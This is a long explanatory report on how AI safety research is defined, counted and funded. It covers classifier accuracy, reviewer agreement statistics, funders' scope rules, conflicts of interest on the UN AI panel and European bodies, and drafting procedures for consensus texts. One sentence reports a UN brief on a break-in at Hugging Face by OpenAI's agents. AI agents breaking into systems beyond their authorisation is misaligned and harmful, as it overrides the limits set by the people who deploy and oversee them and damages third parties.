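The finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall (the share of true safety papers it finds) of 79.8%. Out of every 100 papers it marks as safety research, about 73 are safety research and 27 aren't. It also misses about 18 safety papers, which partly offset the 27 wrongly included, so the total of 100 is only about 9% higher than the true number of 92. That is close enough for estimating the rough size of the field, but if a funder used the same classifier to screen applications, both kinds of error would affect individual projects.

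ETO measured these rates on a collection it had assembled partly by looking for papers likely to be about safety. Such papers are much rarer in the AI literature as a whole, so precision there could be quite different.

The latest figures in ETO's Research Almanac, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety papers with at least one author from an American organisation (21% of the total) and 6,772 with at least one from a Chinese organisation (12%). These shares imply a total of roughly 55,000 to 58,000 papers. ETO's earlier estimates were about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022, in *The state of global AI safety research*, and about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or around 2% of all AI research, in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

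The field has clearly grown, but these totals aren't strictly comparable from one release to the next. The American share fell from 30% in the previous release to 21% in the latest one, too large a drop to result only from moving the six-year window forward by a year. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which probably explains much of the drop.

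### Do two reviewers agree?

The 75% agreement between labellers is hard to interpret alone, because two people who labelled papers at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 100 proposals:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
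| First reviewer rejects | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 30 + 50 = 80 proposals, so raw agreement is 80%. Each accepts 40% and rejects 60%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of proposals and both reject 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52% by chance.

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

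The common label "moderate" for a value like 0.58 is only a convention. The table shows the effect on applicants more clearly, since the second reviewer would have rejected 10 of the 40 proposals that the first accepts. If only one person read each proposal, a quarter of the successful applicants would owe their success to which reviewer they got. A funder with this result should use at least two reviewers per proposal and have a way to settle disagreements.

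The drafter should then read the 20 proposals on which the reviewers disagreed and ask each reviewer which line of the definition they relied on. If many of the disagreements involve the same line, that line needs rewriting or a pair of contrasting examples. If the reviewers had different ideas of what the applicant planned to do, the application form probably needs another question. Some disagreements will be about whether a topic such as discrimination belongs in the programme at all. Whoever runs the programme has to decide those, because better wording can't settle them.

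Kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes, so even a simple difference in strictness can go unnoticed. Suppose the reviewers still jointly accept 30 proposals and reject 50, but the first reviewer alone accepts all of the other 20. Raw agreement is still 80% and kappa is 0.60, almost the same as before. But here the first reviewer is simply more lenient, and a conversation about the threshold might be enough to resolve the disagreement.

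After a revision, the reviewers should judge a fresh set of proposals, since they will remember the old ones. A small improvement is weak evidence that the revision helped. With 100 proposals, the 95% confidence interval around an agreement score of 0.58 runs from about 0.42 to 0.75, so a rise to 0.65 could easily be luck.

ETO reports 75% raw agreement for its own labelling but doesn't give a kappa. If both labellers had marked half of the papers as safety research, kappa would be 0.50. If both had marked only a fifth, it would be 0.22, because two people who reject most papers will often agree by chance. Publishing the full two-by-two table would let readers calculate kappa.

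A very high kappa doesn't show that a definition is good. For example, reviewers would agree almost perfectly on a rule that admitted only papers with "safety" in the title, but that rule would define AI safety research poorly.

### Search terms as a hidden definition

Reviewers can judge only the papers that a search finds. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to know what AI safety research covers, and worried that people had come to equate it with existential risk. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that contained an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design, training or removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following links from 11 influential papers.

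They then screened out papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't mention the need for safe AI as part of their motivation, or applied only to a very specific domain. That left 383 papers, about 14% of the original set.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward signal, and included the papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making technology reliable, and that the field should welcome people with varied motivations.

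The search terms probably contributed to this result. Statisticians commonly use "robust" to describe methods that cope with noisy data, so a search for the word tends to find many papers about noise. The terms did not include "fair", "bias", "explain" or "privacy", so a paper on discrimination in lending could be missed if its title, abstract and keywords used none of the three safety words. Even if the search found the paper, the screeners might have removed it for being about a single domain.

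The choice of databases also affects what a review finds. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums, where some communities mainly discuss AI safety, and most preprints. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the field's recent growth. Existential risk is a common subject on those forums, so its small share of the 383 papers is weak evidence about its share of the whole field. The review is much stronger evidence that a large body of peer-reviewed safety work deals with ordinary failures of current systems.

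They also accept that adding their own keywords to papers introduced some bias, but think the effect is minimal because there were so many papers. A large sample averages out random errors but doesn't correct for annotators consistently misreading the same kind of paper, so having two annotators label a sample of the papers would have been useful.

A more recent count uses a narrower definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. Fairness and explainability were separate classes. Interpretability overlaps with explainability but counted as safety, and was the largest subfield, with 657 papers.

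The newer project used a narrower definition than ETO but found about twice the share of safety papers, 4.2% compared with 2%. The two projects counted different literatures. ETO covered all English-language AI research up to 2023, while the newer count covers three selective conferences and includes 2026, when safety reached 8.3% of accepted papers. Anyone who quotes a percentage for the size of the field should also give the definition and the set of papers used. The newer project published its classification prompt and the model's reasoning for each paper, so outsiders can check disputed cases. ETO can't release its underlying database because of licensing restrictions.

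### How funders write their terms

Funders can exclude work for reasons unrelated to whether it is safety research. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several partners, including Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences, announced a fund of up to $10 million for work on risks that arise when many AI agents interact on behalf of different people or organisations. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists four areas to support: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents to identify and trust one another, and oversight of whole populations of agents.

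The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists work the fund won't support: alignment, interpretability and robustness research on individual agents; purely conceptual or policy-oriented work; simple game-theory models with no credible route to realistic agents; and commercial product development. The first group is clearly safety research, but the funders leave some topics out because other programmes already cover them or because they don't concern interactions between agents. If another organisation used this list to define AI safety, it would exclude most of the field.

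The rule on capabilities is more widely useful. The fund excludes a proposal, "regardless of framing", if it would mainly improve performance on some task and treats safety as a side issue. Reviewers can check this against the work plan and budget without judging whether the applicant is sincere. The selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* also include whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. A funder could use this criterion to turn away safety work that a company would do anyway.

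The UK AI Security Institute took a more open approach with the Alignment Project, which it launched with a coalition of funders in 2025. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Applicants had to address one of the two challenges set out in the institute's *Our priority research areas*: preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even if they attempt them, or designing systems that don't attempt such actions.

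The UK AI Security Institute set out the full scope of its Alignment Project in a long list of research questions, arranged by discipline, and dealt with some borderline topics in its answers to applicants. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it answered a question about governance and policy studies by welcoming non-technical applications that fitted the project's priorities. It also allowed work on data privacy and on software or hardware security "if linked to AI safety and security risks". ETO's list would exclude much of this work. The condition is easy to meet in an application, because an applicant with an ordinary privacy project can add a paragraph about AI risk. Reviewers would need to check whether the link affects what the team plans to do.

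ETO leaves unclear papers out, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* encouraged uncertain applicants to apply and let the institute decide. Both choices make sense. Unclear papers add noise to a count, but a funder spends perhaps an hour reading an extra application and may never find out if it has scared off a good applicant. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* is similarly open to work that is not clearly in scope, describing its list of research questions as "not exhaustive".

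An open scope leaves more to the reviewers' judgment, and in the Alignment Project they didn't all have to use the same standard. Every application had to meet criteria for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver, but each funder in the coalition could also score it by its own criteria. Low agreement between two funders would therefore be partly by design, so a drafter who wanted to test the wording would have to compare reviewers working for the same funder.

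### The four proposals under ETO's list

| Proposal | Reason to include it | Reason to exclude it | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reading a model's internal workings | Explainability is on the list | None obvious | In |
| B: training a chatbot to follow instructions | Alignment with human intentions is on the list | General improvements in performance are out | Probably in |
| C: auditing a hiring model for bias | Unwanted bias is on the list | None obvious | In |
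| D: testing whether a model can break into computers | Testing, monitoring and control are on the list | A practice network is not a real deployment | Unclear |

Proposal B has a stronger case here than under the definitions by aim and effect, because a chatbot that follows instructions performs its intended function more effectively. The result could depend on how the company describes the work. ETO considers a paper less likely to qualify if it stresses benchmark gains as evidence of its value, so a reviewer might accept a paper about misunderstood instructions and reject one about the same training that opened with a leaderboard score.

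ETO's definition does not clearly cover Proposal D, because it defines side effects by what a system's creator or deployer intends. If a criminal deploys a model to break into computers, the break-in is what the deployer intended, so it is hard to call it a side effect. The instruction to assume acceptable intentions helps only when reviewers have no evidence to the contrary, and the laboratory wants to find out what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. Some reviewers would admit the project as testing, while others would find its status unclear and apply the rule that unclear cases stay out. A drafter could fix this by adding deliberate misuse to the definition and listing tests of dangerous capabilities as in scope, even in a simulated setting.

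## Choosing the experts and handling conflicts of interest

Someone has to write the list of what counts as safety research and decide the cases on which reviewers disagree. A funder's panel ruling on the four proposals would need someone who understands interpretability, a lawyer who knows discrimination cases and a specialist in computer intrusion. For Proposal B, the chatbot trained on raters' preferences, many of the people who know most about such training work for companies that sell chatbots. Those companies would gain if it counted as safety research.

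A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that could bias an expert's judgement or appear to. AI experts often have one. The UN had to deal with this when it set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel's founders faced the same choices as anyone appointing a smaller group to define safety research, though the panel itself doesn't define it.

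### Who nominates

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the panel, required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. According to the UN's *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office.

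Governments had argued about how much say they should have in selecting experts. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments more involved in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tech Policy Press reported that Iran wanted selection to stay "firmly under the authority of Member States".

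Governments are more likely to use the findings if they help choose the experts, but they may prefer loyal experts to critical ones. An open call lets in people no government would have put forward. Whoever draws up the shortlist then has most of the power, and outsiders may not be able to tell how they used it. The United States complained about "the non-transparent way" the panel was chosen, according to Newsday.

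The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said helped to manage a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a country that objected to one candidate had to accept the whole list, reject it or abstain. A single vote makes it harder for governments to trade seats, but it leaves objections to individual candidates unresolved. An organiser could address these by inviting them before the vote and publishing a reasoned answer to each.

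### Size and balance

An early UN draft proposed an expert committee of 20 and a separate advisory committee of 40, but the final resolution created one panel of 40. A large panel can cover more subjects and regions, but it takes longer to agree and may settle on cautious wording. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Assembly in June that its first report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

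The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The UN's *Panel Members* lists 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

Nationality is only a rough guide to where people work, though. At least seven of the 40 members have posts at American universities or companies, including those from Senegal, Iran, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They may know both countries well. But if the aim is to learn how AI affects countries with little computing power or research money, a rule about where members have recently worked would be better than one about nationality.

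The limit on affiliations has a similar gap. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce each have only one member, but nothing limits how many seats technology companies hold in total.

Most members are computer scientists or work in closely related fields. The others include a philosopher, a scholar of children's rights and a physicist. Such a mix can influence a panel's conclusions even if no member has a financial interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel's July report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives much less space to the harms of existing systems. They think this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked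 its topics. A panel of specialists in catastrophic risk could similarly leave Proposal C, the bias audit, out of safety research only because none of its members works on discrimination.

### Company employees on the panel

The main argument for including company employees is that they have information nobody else has. Developers see how a model behaves during training, often months before outsiders can test it. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) say industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and think these professionals would share more of it in regular, structured meetings.

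The argument against appointing company employees is that they depend on the companies they are assessing. UN panel members serve in a personal capacity, but their employers still pay them. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, and notes that some of those companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Adding a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and the chief executive of CoastGIS brings the count to at least seven.

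In a proposal written at Oxford in response to an early UN draft, Morse and colleagues suggested that a core committee of 15 to 20 experts without ties to industry or government write the annual report. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts, would supply the material. Up to three experts in each group could have industry ties. Companies and civil society would have separate councils to comment on drafts.

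The Assembly adopted neither the ban nor the cap. Members from big American technology companies make up 10% of the UN panel, which is below the 15–20% that the Oxford cap would allow in a working group. But the panel writes its own annual report, and Morse and colleagues wanted only people with no industry ties to do that job.

The panel also split into seven working groups, and members chose which to join. If each member joined one, the average group would have fewer than six people, and three company employees could make up half of it. The cap on company employees in small groups should therefore be a percentage.

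Any cap also needs a definition of what counts as a tie. Morse and colleagues would count current employees and consultants who receive significant payments, but not former employees. Someone who left an AI company last month and kept a large shareholding might therefore qualify as independent. People with joint appointments are also hard to classify. Salesforce's chief scientist, for example, is a professor at Stanford.

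Companies can also have their own body. In July 2026, Common Dreams reported that the UN and the ITU were convening an AI for Good Global Commission, with Salesforce's chief executive as co-chair and Amazon's among the members. One advantage is that people are unlikely to mistake this commission for an independent scientific panel. However, its members may have easier access to presidents than the scientists on such a panel do.

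### What members disclose

A June 2025 draft of the resolution (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. It covers financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality but no longer mentions potential or perceived conflicts, so a candidate could more easily leave out a tie they consider harmless.

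The resolution has no rules on who reviews the disclosures, whether the public can see them or when a member must withdraw from a discussion (recusal). Oweke points out that assemblies of governments set such rules for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, whereas the AI panel had to write its own. On the day of the appointments, the UK urged the new members to agree on their procedures and publish them.

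In June, the European Union asked the co-chairs how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given how many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa answered a similar question from Pakistan at the end of the meeting, describing a balanced membership, people serving as individuals, collective drafting in which anyone can challenge the wording, and continued engagement with every region. These arrangements make it harder for one biased member to control the text, but they don't settle whether an employee of Meta should sit out a discussion about Meta.

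Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the July report. It did name the panel's funders, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Other scientific bodies have found different ways to handle disclosure:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes members' forms in a searchable database.
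- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues recommend published declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts, and recusal rules for the AI panel. Such declarations can be short. Brief notes at the end of their own article disclose that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the website publishing the article has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

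The dispute intensified in September, four days after the panel issued a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, summarised in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Ressa had addressed the general concern in June, when she told the Assembly that members felt the pull of governments and of a field heavily funded by industry, and had "held the line".

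A tie through a donor is harder to judge than a salary from an AI company. A panel member may work for a non-profit whose donor owns shares in an AI company, yet never have dealt with the company. Private donors have funded a good deal of AI safety research, and some have also invested in AI companies, so excluding everyone with such a tie could rule out many of the field's specialists.

Readers can't tell from the panel's conclusions whether these ties matter. The panel criticised OpenAI severely in its brief, so its members were probably not protecting that company. But a sceptic could reply that a donor with money in a rival company would welcome the criticism. Readers can weigh such suspicions only if they know what the ties are. They could have learned this from the panel itself if it had published full declarations with its July report.

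### Red lines in Brussels

An earlier European group had a different kind of dispute over its membership. In 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch had seats, as did academics, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019.

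One of its members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, immediately criticised the result in *Der Tagesspiegel* as "ethics washing", complaining that industry dominated the group and that only four members were ethicists. Metzinger and a colleague had been responsible for drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the chair asked to remove the word "non-negotiable", and then industry representatives and others insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines refer to "critical concerns" instead.

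The group's documents support a milder interpretation. In its public draft of December 2018, the group acknowledged that its members disagreed about how serious these concerns were and asked readers for their views. The Commission had also asked for voluntary guidelines, which could not have banned anything. The final version still discussed citizen scoring and lethal weapons, and two months later the group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. Even Metzinger considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

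Both accounts could be true. A group that includes many companies and wants broad agreement will probably drop absolute language, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Finding out whether commercial interests made the difference would require knowing who proposed each change and the reason they gave, which an organiser can ask the secretariat to record from the start. Appointing more ethicists would also help, since four in a group of 52 can write a first draft but will struggle to defend it.

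### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Membership matters even more when a document has legal weight. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, which is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. A company that follows the relevant standards can be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the technology industry has far too much influence over AI standards. The campaign group identified 143 participants in this work. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while 16% represented academia and 9% civil society (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

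These 143 people may be only part of the committee. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts JTC 21 at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. If there were exactly 300, including everyone the campaigners identified, the true shares could fall anywhere in these ranges:

| Group | Share of the 143 identified | Lowest possible share of 300 | Highest possible share of 300 |
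|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 38% | 18% | 70% |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | 26% | 78% |
| Academia | 16% | 8% | 60% |
| Civil society | 9% | 4% | 57% |

The extremes are unlikely, because they would require either all or none of the unidentified members to come from one group. But the 143 are not a random sample, since people who announce their committee work online, as an Oracle executive did on LinkedIn, are presumably easier to find. The 55% figure also depends on counting consultants with companies, although some consultants may work for public bodies. The count is reasonable evidence that industry is the largest group among the participants whom outsiders can identify, but it doesn't establish that industry has a majority on the whole committee.

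A published membership list would settle most questions about whose interests a standards committee represents. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish the members of JTC 21, their joint committee on AI standards, or the interests they represent. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry. In earlier answers to the Observatory, the European Commission (2025) said that inclusiveness was a priority and that several EU officials were following the work, which is more involvement than usual.

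Defenders of industry participation also argue that companies have the technical knowledge, and that because drafting standards is unpaid, the participants are mostly people whose employers will pay for their time. Technical knowledge is a good reason to include engineers, but it doesn't show that they should outnumber everyone else. Engineers may know how to measure a hiring model's error rate, but they have no special authority on how much discrimination is acceptable. The lack of pay explains the imbalance but doesn't justify it, and the obvious remedy is to pay other people to take part.

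The EU already does this to some extent by funding European organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work. Commenting on draft standards is a cheaper way to be heard, and ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, explains that stakeholders in the countries covered by CEN and CENELEC can do so without belonging to a national standards body. But by then the committee has already chosen the structure and most of the wording, and a small charity may not have anyone who can read a long technical draft in time.

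### Signs of trouble and what to do about them

An organiser should worry if outsiders have to piece together the membership list, or if nobody can explain why a draft lost its strongest wording. Another bad sign is a panel that answers questions about its conflict rules by describing how diverse or principled its members are. None of these proves the panel is biased, but each makes bias hard to rule out.

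Disclosure is the easiest remedy and makes the others possible. A form that covers only a member's own income would miss the kind of tie that Byline Times reported. Members should also name their employer's main donors and say whether, as far as they know, those donors hold shares in AI companies. The answers need to be public, or at least go to a committee with the power to act on them.

Recusal works well when a panel is deciding a single case, but poorly when it is writing the definition of safety research, because nearly every specialist gains if the definition includes their own subject. An interpretability professor whose grants depend on work like Proposal A has a stake even without a link to any company. If everyone with a stake withdrew, hardly anyone who understood the subject would be left. For the definition, it is better to balance the interests on the panel and include some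 members from outside the field.

Paid places help people who lack time but not those who lack a technical background, so the budget may also need to cover training or an adviser. The money should come from a pooled fund, because having one company or government pay for the civil society seats directly would create a new conflict of interest.

Capping the number of seats each group can hold keeps any one group from dominating but still lets its members share what they know. On a ten-person panel, a 20% cap would allow two company employees. When the panel discussed Proposal B, those two could explain how training on raters' preferences works and answer questions, then leave the room before the other eight voted.

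## Drafting the text, consulting and reaching agreement

A panel appointed to define AI safety research needs a procedure for writing a first draft, hearing objections from others and ending the debate. The bodies that set priorities and rules for AI have used four main procedures.

| | Expert report | Consensus conference | Negotiated code | Formal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025 | Any ISO/IEC standard |
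| Who writes | Over 30 writers under a chair | Three lead writers and four other coordinators | 13 independent experts | Experts in a working group |
| Who comments | Government nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | A steering committee and over 100 participants | About 1,000 stakeholders | National standards bodies |
| Who can block | The chair | Nobody has a formal veto | The Commission and member states; companies can refuse to sign | A large enough minority of voters |
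| What ends it | The chair settles the wording | The writers publish after several rounds of comments | Official approval | A final vote |
| How long | About a year | About two months after the meeting | Just over nine months to the final text | Up to three years to reach the final vote, or four with an extension |

The Singapore figure flatters the conference a little, because the writers had a draft before anyone met.

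### A report under a chair

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition of what became the International AI Safety Report. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, appointed the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. The countries represented at the Bletchley Park summit and the UN nominated an advisory panel, which had to meet at least twice while the writers worked on each version.

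The rules also covered disagreements. The chair and the secretariat, which ran the project, would first try to get the panel to agree. If that failed, the chair would decide. Panel members who still disagreed after reading a near-final version could have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The second edition went through more layers of review. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to outside specialists, then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers considered all the feedback but used it only where they thought it appropriate, so no reviewer had a veto. Planning started in February 2025 and the report came out a year later.

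Giving one person the final decision makes it easy to change a report's scope. After consulting widely, Bengio's team narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel, it dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition had covered. In an ISO or IEC committee, by contrast, even an agreed expansion of a document's scope needs a two-thirds vote.

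The drawback is that outsiders can't easily tell which comments the writers rejected, or why. An organiser who copies this procedure could publish every comment with a short reply, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Readers could then check whether the chair had ignored a whole group of reviewers.

The US National Academies also run rapid expert consultations, such as the one on AI and cybersecurity that Kearney mentions. These are faster than the academies' consensus studies, which often take a year or more, and they usually involve fewer people and a narrower question. A rapid consultation would suit a question such as whether tests of a model's hacking ability should count as safety research, but it would be a risky way to define the whole field, because outsiders would have little time to point out what the small group had missed.

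### A consensus conference

Before the meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, Casper, Mindermann and their fellow writers updated the previous year's edition, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of research priorities. They sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending, and revised it several times in response to written and in-person comments. They published the final version in July.

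The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and of government institutes in the UK, Japan and South Korea. They took part as individuals, so their employers haven't necessarily accepted the result. Still, people from competing companies and countries could object to the priorities, which makes the list more useful to a funder than one written by a single laboratory.

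It is harder to tell how much any contributor agreed with. The writers say they aimed for points of "broad consensus", but they don't mention a vote in their account of the process. The 100 participants could not have discussed every line in two days, since five minutes of speaking time each would have taken more than eight hours. Some contributors may have objected to a paragraph and been overruled, and others may never have read it closely. An organiser could ask participants to mark each priority as "agree", "disagree" or "no view", and publish the totals.

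Starting from an existing report saves time, but it means the two documents aren't independent. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper helped write both documents, and Sören Mindermann advised Bengio on the first before becoming a lead writer of the second. Agreement between the two documents that a topic is important is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones.

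The Singapore Consensus limits its scope to technical research on general-purpose AI, which excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Proposal C, the bias audit, is also excluded because the hiring model does only one job. The same audit could have qualified if the employer had used a general-purpose chatbot to score the CVs, even though the harm to applicants would be the same.

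These limits probably made agreement easier. Researchers from China, India and the United States can discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities without settling which government should regulate it. The writers added a guide that sorts the research priorities by policy area, such as child safety or biological security, but they describe the text as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

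The writers' test was that research should make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", but not everything they included fits it. The 2025 edition had three broad areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth, because a growing number of incidents had convinced the writers that prevention wasn't enough. This area includes monitoring how people use AI, responding to incidents and repairing vulnerable software faster.

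One priority in the new area is screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a biological weapon. Such screening might prevent an attack, but it wouldn't make any AI system more trustworthy. A definition based on preventing harm from AI would cover it. Whenever drafters add a topic, they should therefore check that the scope sentence still describes the list.

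The organisers put their advice on managing AI agents in a companion report with ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. Some are well established, while others, especially those for systems with many agents, depend on ongoing research. Keeping the advice separate was sensible because disagreement about company practice needn't delay agreement on what to research.

### A negotiated code

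People argue harder over a text's wording when it carries legal weight. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice describes how they can meet those duties. The drafting of the code shows what happens when the people a text will affect help write it, although the code doesn't define safety research.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's AI Office invited participants to the drafting process in July 2024 and held an online opening meeting with nearly 1,000 people on 30 September. The Office divided the work among four groups and appointed independent experts to chair them, 13 in all according to Euronews (2025).

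The experts wrote a draft, and participants could comment on it in meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also met the AI companies in separate workshops. They then revised the text and started another round.

The drafting moved quickly. The working groups discussed the first draft in the week of 18 November, and the second came out on 19 December. In between, the chairs had to deal with 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 with 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to companies whose models could pose the most serious risks. Written comments were due by 30 March, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), so respondents, including small charities, had 19 days to read the draft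 and reply.

The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

Both civil society groups and companies complained about the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes meetings in which participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. They had to submit questions beforehand and vote on which should be answered, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Sources told the campaigners that the AI Office never circulated minutes of the company workshops, despite promising to. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

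Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, estimates that developers made up only about 4% of stakeholders. It argues that developers deserved a bigger role because they understood the technology and would have to apply the code.

Both sides may have had their facts right. But participants had no vote on the text, so each side's numbers mattered less than its access to the experts writing it, and the companies had more access. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end.

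The chairs had a good reason to meet companies separately, since companies could explain which measures would work in practice, but that doesn't justify withholding the minutes. Publishing a short summary after each workshop, with trade secrets removed, would have let everyone else respond to what the companies told the chairs.

Some wording did become weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that earlier drafts would have required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. The third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The companies had lobbied for changes of this kind, so they may plausibly have influenced the result. The drafts alone can't prove it, because the chairs were also trying to simplify the text and had hundreds of other comments to consider.

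The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, could block the code by refusing to approve it. The companies had no formal veto, but the code is voluntary and would have achieved little if none of them had signed. Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reports that Meta and Google were still undecided about signing the day after the final version was published, and that a trade association representing both considered the code disproportionate. The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

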